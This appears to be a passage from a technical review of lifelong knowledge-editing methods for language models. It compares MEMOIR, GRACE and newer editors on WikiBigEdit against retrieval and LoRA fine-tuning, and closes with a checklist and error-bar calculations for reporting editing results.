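After 7,000 edits, MEMOIR scored 0.08 lower than GRACE on edited prompts and 0.01 lower on locality, but 0.54 higher on rewordings. That is a good tradeoff for most uses, but a developer who needs certain exact prompts answered correctly might still prefer GRACE.

The comparison doesn't include the unedited model, but the ablation in which MEMOIR chose its masks at random probably approximates it. Two random masks share about 29% of their components, well below the 40% threshold, so the added matrix should almost never switch on. This version scored 0.31 on edited prompts, 0.30 on rewordings and 1.00 on locality, almost the same as Defer. GRACE's 0.31 on rewordings at 7,000 edits is therefore about what Llama 3 would score without editing.

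Another version derived each mask from the exact input, so a rewording got an unrelated mask. It scored 0.95, 0.31 and 1.00, which is close to GRACE's pattern. The full MEMOIR scored 0.94, 0.85 and 1.00, and the difference is good evidence that the similarity between masks produces the generalisation.

Wang and colleagues describe MEMOIR as giving each edit a distinct subset of the parameters, but these subsets must overlap because only three masks of 4,096 columns fit into 14,336 without sharing any. Thousands of edits must therefore overwrite one another to some extent, which may be why the score on edited prompts fell from 0.94 at 1,000 edits to 0.87 at 15,000. After 1,000 edits, accuracy on the earliest 100 was still near 0.90, compared with 0.71 for AlphaEdit.

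MEMOIR also edits slowly. A run of 1,000 edits to Llama 3 took about three hours, or 11 seconds per edit, while Ma and colleagues report 0.10 seconds for StableEdit on the same model. The unedited model's score of nearly 0.3 suggests that the test gives partial credit for matching tokens. GRACE in particular did far worse when Yang, Sun and colleagues let Llama 3 write its answers freely.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

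Most of these comparisons use old datasets with at most about 20,000 edits. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one, WikiBigEdit, by comparing successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. A language model turned each new or changed fact into a question and answer, producing 506,035 pairs across eight periods. Each period also has reworded questions, questions in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective, questions about similar facts that did not change, and questions that combine two changed facts.

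These are real changes to a database, though many don't reflect recent events. One question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian scholar. Wikidata's editors had presumably added a missing fact, and a language model might already know such a fact. The five models tested scored between 41% and 50% on the questions before any update.

Thede and colleagues compared editors with two simpler approaches. The first, retrieval-augmented generation, stores all the question-answer pairs outside the model. For each new question, a search program finds the two most similar stored questions and puts them, with their answers, in the prompt. The alternative is continual fine-tuning with LoRA, in which the model trains on each period's questions in turn, passing over them ten times. In a variant with merging, only a quarter of each period's weight change goes into the model:

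$$W_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\,W_{\text{before}} + 0.25\,W_{\text{after}}.$$

The editors did badly. On Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE kept up with retrieval for almost 500 edits but then declined, and within 10,000 edits the model scored about the same as before any editing. GRACE was not tested. The table gives averages over the five models and eight periods, with each period scored after its own update.

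| Approach | Changed facts | Rewordings | Two-fact questions | Similar unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4% | 43.3% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| Continual LoRA | 52.8% | 47.2% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3% | 58.3% | 47.4% | 55.7% |
| Retrieval | 97.1% | 84.3% | 48.6% | 54.1% |

Retrieval was nearly perfect on the changed facts because the prompt usually contained the exact question and its answer, but it roughly doubled the time needed to answer. It helped much less with questions that required two facts, since the search found both only about 10% of the time. Its accuracy on reworded questions from earlier periods also fell as the store filled up, so even a method that deletes nothing can show a kind of forgetting.

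Merging scored better than leaving the model unedited on all four measures. Continual LoRA without merging scored worse than the unedited model on two of them. Part of its poor average comes from Mistral, which broke down during the run and averaged 29% on the changed facts. LoRA without merging was ahead of merging for roughly the first 100,000 edits and behind afterwards, so it would have come out ahead in a short enough experiment.

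The last column evidently shows accuracy rather than locality, since the unedited model would score 100% on locality but scores 45% here. Accuracy rises by about ten points with merging and retrieval, so many answers changed, mostly for the better. Some of the gain may come from learning the dataset's answer style.

The fine-tuned models also had an easier task than the editors, because they could revisit tens of thousands of questions within each period while the editors processed theirs in sequence. This weakens the case that fine-tuning is better when each correction has to take effect at once, but not the practical conclusion for a developer who can collect changes and update the model every few weeks.

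### Later results on WikiBigEdit

Newer editors have done much better on this dataset. Ma and colleagues ran UltraEdit and StableEdit through 500,000 of its edits, 100 at a time, but did not test retrieval or merging. Their unedited Mistral scored about ten points lower than Thede and colleagues', so the raw scores are not comparable. To correct for this, the percentages in brackets show each gain as a share of the possible improvement.

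| Approach on Mistral 7B | Changed facts, before and after | Rewordings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with merging | 48.8 → 61.8 (25%) | 47.0 → 57.2 (19%) |
| UltraEdit | 39.1 → 71.8 (54%) | 38.2 → 65.6 (44%) |
| StableEdit | 39.1 → 74.5 (58%) | 38.2 → 67.8 (48%) |
| Retrieval | 48.8 → 99.3 (99%) | 47.0 → 85.9 (73%) |

At this scale, simple fine-tuning beat ROME, MEMIT and WISE, but it probably doesn't beat the newest editors. Retrieval still has a clear lead. A direct test of all four approaches with the same scoring method would be useful, especially since UltraEdit's scores elsewhere fell steeply when the model generated its answers freely.

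The unedited models' scores need checking too. Ma and colleagues list the unedited Llama 3 at 24.9% on the changed facts and 35.5% on their rewordings. These two scores are about one point apart for the other two models in the table, so the 24.9% may be a misprint. If the true value is around 36%, subtracting 24.9% would overstate every editor's gain by about 11 points. Filtering a dataset also changes the unedited score, so the 99% that Yang and colleagues report for LocFT-BF on their filtered version of WikiBigEdit is not directly comparable with these scores.

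### A reporting checklist

A report on an editor should let a reader work out what the editor added, what it cost and how far to trust the difference. It should:

- Score the unedited model on every set of questions, with the same prompts and marking as the edited one.
- Give edit success, generalisation, locality, edit retention and upstream retention separately, and put any average after them.
- Repeat the tests at several points in the run, for example after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits and at the end.
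- Run the same edits in several shuffled orders and show the result of each.
- State the number of questions and of distinct facts behind each score, with an error bar.
- Add a random weight change of matched size if the report claims that editing does some special harm.

For a score $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is at most about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.82 on 1,000 edited prompts in the T5 experiment, which gives a standard error of 0.012 and an interval of ±0.024. But those prompts were 200 facts in five wordings each. If the wordings of a fact always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 200 independent results, and the interval widens to ±0.053. For $m$ wordings per fact whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by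 a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the interval is ±0.041.

Counting how many answers got worse and how many got better also gives a more accurate error bar for the difference between two models. GRACE's upstream score on 1,000 questions was 0.69, which is 0.03 below the unedited model's. Suppose each answer is scored as either right or wrong. If 30 right answers became wrong and none improved, the loss is 0.03 ± 0.011, which is clearly real. If 130 became wrong and 100 became right, the loss is 0.03 ± 0.030, which could be chance.

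None of these intervals accounts for the order of the edits, which can matter far more. Anand applied the same AlphaEdit edits to Qwen in three different orders. The mean MMLU score was 34.6%, and a 95% interval calculated from the three runs is about ±37 points. An interval based only on the number of questions is roughly ±5 points.
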